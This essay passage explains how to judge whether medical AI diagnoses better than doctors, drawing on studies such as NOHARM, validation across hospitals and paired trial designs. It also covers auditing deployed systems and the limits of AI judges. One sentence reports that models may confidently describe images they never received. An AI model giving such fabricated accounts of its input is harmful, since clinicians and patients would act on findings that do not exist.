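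The weight of 24 comes from NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how much harm an AI's medical advice could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 cases in which a generalist doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Eight language models suggested actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and the researchers reduced these to 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option. An AI makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a needed one, and the error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

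The current version of the study tests 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the safest system and 24.6% for the least safe. (The maximum of 22.2% given earlier comes from the first version, which tested 31 models.) Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who looked only for dangerous advice would have missed most of them.

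These percentages don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The program that marked the answers often counted an action as missing if the AI had only implied it, and a doctor might have supplied that action. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to these numbers barely altered the ranking of the models. That is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. Researchers who compare an AI with doctors should therefore publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

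In NOHARM, experts judge how severe each error is, but some studies can use a physical measure. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, the 2023 study of blood clots in the lungs, recorded where each missed clot was. Radiologists missed 60, including two in the large central arteries or their first branches. The AI missed 23, all in smaller branches. By this measure, the clots the AI missed were also less serious.

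### Other hospitals and other patients

That study took place at one Dutch hospital. Other researchers had tested the same commercial product at three other hospitals in 2022, with a different result:

| | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's specificity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital | 96.8% | 91.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Three other hospitals | 92.6% | 90% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

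At the Dutch hospital, the AI was better than the radiologists on both measures. At the other three hospitals, it would wrongly flag 42 of every 1,000 patients without a clot, compared with nine for the radiologists, and its small lead in sensitivity could have been due to chance. The two studies settled disputed cases in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that had read only the Dutch study could have adopted the AI expecting fewer false alarms and ended up with more.

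More recent systems have the same problem. Yesil (2026), in *AI Tremor Models Fail Across Different Hospitals*, describes models that use wearable motion sensors to distinguish two kinds of tremor that look alike but need different treatment. Their accuracy collapsed outside the hospital where they were developed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which is about AI that detects lung nodules, cites performance losses of up to 24% when researchers tested imaging AI on outside data.

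But an AI's accuracy does not always fall much on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, includes a prostate MRI system whose area under the ROC curve was 0.95 on data like its training data and 0.91 on outside data, and a chest CT system that went from 0.91 to 0.90. A system for finding multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 on outside scans when its developers added computer-generated images to the training data, and 0.836 when they did not. Changing the scanner can also have little effect. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same slides on three machines, and most slides got the same grade each time. This comparison does not measure the effects of differences between patients or in how laboratories prepare slides.

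An AI that is less accurate at a new hospital may still diagnose better than doctors, because the patients there may be harder for doctors too. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates the effect of different patients from a failure of the model. The method scores each new patient by how closely they resemble the patients the model learned from, then examines how errors change with that score. At one hospital, errors grew gradually as resemblance decreased, then jumped among the tenth of patients with the least resemblance. Such a hospital might use the AI for most patients and leave the unusual ones to its doctors.

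A hospital can find out whether the AI is better than its own doctors by running the AI for a few months without showing anyone the results, then comparing both with an independent standard. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) suggests first running the same software on the archives of several hospitals, before any doctor sees its output. The paper found that the obstacle was usually a lack of systems for installing, monitoring and correcting AI, and rarely the AI's performance. Community hospitals are the worst equipped, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

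The same check is necessary for groups of patients within a hospital. Suppose doctors find 85% of cancers in every group, while the AI finds 92% in four-fifths of patients and 82% in the rest. On average the AI finds 90%, five points more than the doctors, but a fifth of patients would do better with the doctors. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for the worst-performing group as well as for each site and scanner.

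Accuracy is hard to check in small groups of patients. If the AI finds 33 of 40 cancers in such a group, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%, so researchers can't tell whether it is worse than the doctors. They would have to recruit more patients from that group or combine data from several hospitals. The evidence for language models is often weaker still. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

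### When better detection helps patients

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. In 2006, Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes explained when researchers can infer this benefit from accuracy and when they need a randomised trial. That depends mainly on whether the new test finds the same kind of disease as the old one.

If an AI finds the same patients as doctors but raises fewer false alarms, evidence of its accuracy is usually enough. Earlier trials have shown whether treatment works for these patients, and the healthy people whom the AI clears avoid unnecessary biopsies. But equal sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the AI and the doctors find the same patients. They could each find 90 of 100 cancers and have only 80 in common.

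If the AI finds extra cases, past treatment trials may not apply to them, because those trials enrolled people whose disease the existing tests could detect. The extra cases may be earlier or milder. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) identifies two assumptions behind any claim that these patients will benefit. Their risk without treatment must be high enough to justify treating them, and treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as it did in the trials.

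For example, suppose a drug halves the risk of a serious event but causes serious harm in 3% of the people who take it. Patients whom doctors already diagnose have a 20% risk of the event, so treating 100 of them prevents ten events and harms three people. Patients whom only the AI diagnoses have a 2% risk, so treating 100 of them prevents one event and still harms three people. Treatment leaves this second group worse off on average, even though the AI diagnosed them all correctly.

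This is a concern with blood clots in the lungs. The Dutch radiologists missed 60 clots, 46 of them in the small branches called subsegmental arteries. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* itself notes that doctors often overdiagnose small clots. The AI's higher sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that it would help the additional patients it diagnoses.

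Staub and colleagues give a similar example from breast cancer. MRI finds tumours that conventional imaging doesn't show, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. This may control the cancer better, but some women with false alarms lose healthy tissue, even a whole breast. The case for MRI would be stronger if researchers showed that women with these extra tumours have a higher risk of recurrence, and that more extensive surgery works about equally well whether the disease is limited or widespread. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* also accepts a strong biological reason to expect surgery to work equally well. If doubt remains, researchers need a trial in these patients.

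When an AI clears people whom doctors would have treated, most of them benefit by avoiding unnecessary treatment, but a few are ill and go untreated. Researchers can follow the people the AI clears to see whether enough of them become ill to outweigh the benefit.

A trial can give everyone both tests and randomise only the people whose results differ, as *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes. Suppose the AI and the doctors disagree about 500 of 10,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign 250 of them to care based on the AI's answer and 250 to care based on the doctors' answer. If 25 patients in the AI group and 50 in the doctors' group have a serious event, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 2 of every 1,000 trials.

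A conventional trial would assign 5,000 patients to the AI and 5,000 to the doctors. It would include the same disagreements, but 4,750 patients in each group would get the same care either way. If 10% of these had a serious event, they would add 475 events to each group and bring the totals to 500 and 525, a difference that could easily be chance. Randomising only the disagreements is therefore far more efficient, but it is ethical only if doctors are unsure which answer is right. If they believed that the AI had found a dangerous tumour, they could not justify withholding its answer.

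Randomised trials that compare what happened to patients are useful even when nobody can establish who was ill, because they don't need a correct diagnosis for each patient. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* points out that if the reference standard is missing or imperfect, such a trial may be the only way to assess a test's value. Planning one requires a guess about how often patients will do well, and *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a way to correct the number of participants partway through if that guess was wrong.

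### Checking the AI over time

An AI that was better than doctors last year may not be better now. The hospital may have bought new scanners or started treating different patients, or the developer may have updated the software. The easiest way to monitor the AI is to review every case where a doctor disagrees with it, but this misses any error that both made.

In the Dutch study, for example, nobody rechecked the 2,588 patients whom both the AI and the radiologists had cleared. If 30 of them had a clot, the AI's sensitivity was 92.9% instead of 96.8%. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know how many patients it is sending home undiagnosed.

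Reviewing only the cases where doctors and an AI disagree can make the AI appear to improve while care gets worse. Suppose an AI misses 50 cancers a year and doctors catch 30 of them, so the review finds 30 misses. As the doctors come to trust the AI, they check it less carefully and catch only 10. The review now finds 10 misses, although the AI still makes 50, and the number of patients whom nobody diagnoses has risen from 20 to 40. Wu and colleagues warn that greater accuracy can encourage such misplaced trust, known as *automation bias*.

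A better method is to draw a random sample of the patients the AI cleared, including those whom doctors also cleared, and find out whether they were ill. This requires an independent test, such as a CT scan after a chest X-ray, or a long enough follow-up, rather than another reading of the same image.

If the hospital checks 3,000 cleared patients and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one miss per 1,000 cleared patients. At a rate of one in 1,000, each patient would have a 99.9% chance of not being a miss, so the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. When a sample contains no misses, the upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of patients checked. One miss among the 3,000 raises the limit to 1.6 per 1,000, and two raise it to 2.1.

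A miss rate of one in 1,000 can be high if the disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, there are ten cases in every 1,000 patients, so an AI that misses one misses about a tenth of them. The independent test may also miss cases. If it catches only 80% of those the AI missed, the upper limit on the AI's miss rate rises from 1 to 1.25 per 1,000.

An audit needs more patients to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy than to rule out a disastrous failure. Suppose the AI's miss rate doubles from one to two per 1,000, and the hospital sets its alarm so that at most 5% of audits would trigger it if the rate hadn't changed. An audit of 3,000 patients would detect the doubling about 39% of the time, and an audit of 10,000 about 84%. Few hospitals could afford 10,000 extra CT scans, and the radiation would be hard to justify, so hospitals that use the same AI could share the work.

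Disease registers can cover everyone else at little cost. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI had about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, if a breast screening programme clears 100,000 women, the register will record about 155 interval cancers. A rise of a quarter, to 194, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the full count would not be available until the next round of screening, about two years later, and the AI could be missing cancers throughout that time.

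Planted cases give a faster warning. The hospital mixes old scans, whose correct answers are known from tissue or follow-up, into the AI's daily work. Many AI systems should give the same answer to the same scan every time, so even one changed answer suggests that someone has altered the software or its settings. Language models often vary from one run to the next, so the hospital should instead look for a fall in their average score.

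Old scans can't show how the AI handles a new scanner or a new kind of patient, so the hospital has to keep adding recent cases to the test. If it adds only cancers that doctors confirmed after the AI flagged them, the test will gradually fill with cancers the AI is good at finding. The hospital should also add cancers discovered after the AI cleared the patient.

### What experts can still check

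Even if an AI diagnoses better than doctors, a doctor who reviews its answers can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose the AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. A doctor reviews every answer, corrects 15 of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct answers, or 19. The number of errors rises from 50 to 54.

Several randomised studies support the view that doctors add little. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises three that measured the AI and the doctors both separately and together:

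| Task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in six written cases, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis in a list of ten, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Management of five written cases, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

The doctors did better with the AI in all three, but never better than the AI by itself. Wu and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a newer model. They gave 101 generalist physicians six NOHARM cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Access improved the physicians' plans, but the physicians often left out the AI's good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

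The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study had useful ideas that the AI lacked. If each doctor had kept their own plan and added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's alone. This is a good argument for letting doctors add to an AI's plan, though not for letting them remove things from it. The scoring may also have understated what doctors can add. The list of possible actions came from language models, so a doctor probably got no credit for a good idea that none of the models had suggested.

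However, another AI could supply some of those ideas. Wu and colleagues found that models scored an average of 2.6 points higher when they reviewed a different model's answer than when they reviewed their own. If the review is only meant to provide a second opinion on the diagnosis, a human may not be the best reviewer.

The second reason is that these studies used prepared cases, which excluded errors such as attaching the wrong patient's scan or having the AI look for the wrong disease. A doctor can catch such errors even if the AI is better at diagnosis.

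One check is whether the input is valid and belongs to the right patient. An AI can read a scan perfectly and still give a dangerous answer if the scan is someone else's. Software can compare names and dates of birth, but a doctor may be the one who notices that the scan shows an appendix the patient had removed years ago. Someone should also confirm that the AI received the scan at all, because Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models may confidently describe images they never received.

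The AI may also lack an important fact, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack algorithm lacked ECGs. A doctor at the bedside may know that the patient has just returned from abroad or has stopped taking a drug. The safest response is usually to give the AI the missing fact and run it again. A doctor who overrules the AI instead has to judge how much the fact should change the diagnosis, and the AI is supposed to be better at that kind of judgement.

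Finally, a doctor can ask whether the target condition is the right one. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) argues for choosing target conditions that are relevant to clinical practice. The AI in the Dutch study looked only for clots in the arteries of the lungs. It could be right that there are none and still miss an infection, a tumour or a clot in the heart that is plainly visible on the same scan and explains the patient's breathlessness. An AI that detects more diseases would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide which findings are worth treating, and that depends partly on what the patient wants.

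These checks can also fail, so hospitals should test them. They could swap a few scans or remove a key fact from test records, then count how many of the changes doctors notice. If doctors rarely notice them, their approval offers little protection.

### Using the AI as the new reference standard

A test that uses an AI's answers as the correct labels cannot show that a newer AI is better than the old one, just as a test labelled by experts cannot show that an AI is better than those experts. Researchers may still be tempted to use the labels of an AI that has outperformed experts, because it is faster and cheaper than a panel of specialists and makes fewer errors.

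Suppose the old AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and it labels 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. It labels 117 people as having cancer, including 27 who don't. Against these labels, a perfect new AI would have an apparent sensitivity of only 77%, because it would flag 90 of the 117. That is better than the 64% it would score against the expert's labels in the earlier example, but a copy of the old AI would score 100%, so anyone choosing between the two by these scores would keep the old one.

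The AI can also become the standard in ordinary care without anyone deciding that it should. If only the patients it flags get a biopsy, there will be no biopsy results for the patients it may have missed. This verification bias, which used to make it hard to compare radiologists with an AI, will then make it hard to compare the AI with any other method.

There is little official guidance on when to replace a reference standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, a review by White, Langendam and colleagues published in August 2026, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that addressed the question. Six of these established a standard for a particular condition, and five of those standards combined several tests. Adding an AI to such a combination could be reasonable for patient care, but the combined standard would favour that AI in any later comparison.

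Glasziou and colleagues offer a solution with their idea of a fair umpire. If the AI replaced experts because it predicted tissue results or patient outcomes better than they did, a newer system should be able to replace the AI by predicting them better still. Researchers therefore need to keep collecting those results and outcomes from a random sample of patients, even after the AI has taken over the routine work.

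With such a sample, an AI can be a useful standard for some purposes. Researchers could use it to test a cheaper device that they expect to be less accurate, because they aren't trying to show that the device is better than the AI. They could also use the sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong and check whether the device makes the same mistakes, then correct the device's scores.

Language models that mark other models' answers need the same caution. Wu and colleagues used language models to match each answer to the physicians' list of actions, and the models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But physicians had already decided which of those actions were harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a jury of AI models to judge harm, cites a study by Nasser in which different language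 models acted as judges. The agreement between their absolute scores was 0.04 on a similar scale, even though each model was consistent with itself. Replacing expert opinion with a single AI judge would therefore make the results depend heavily on which model the researchers picked, and the members of a jury could agree and still share the same mistakes.
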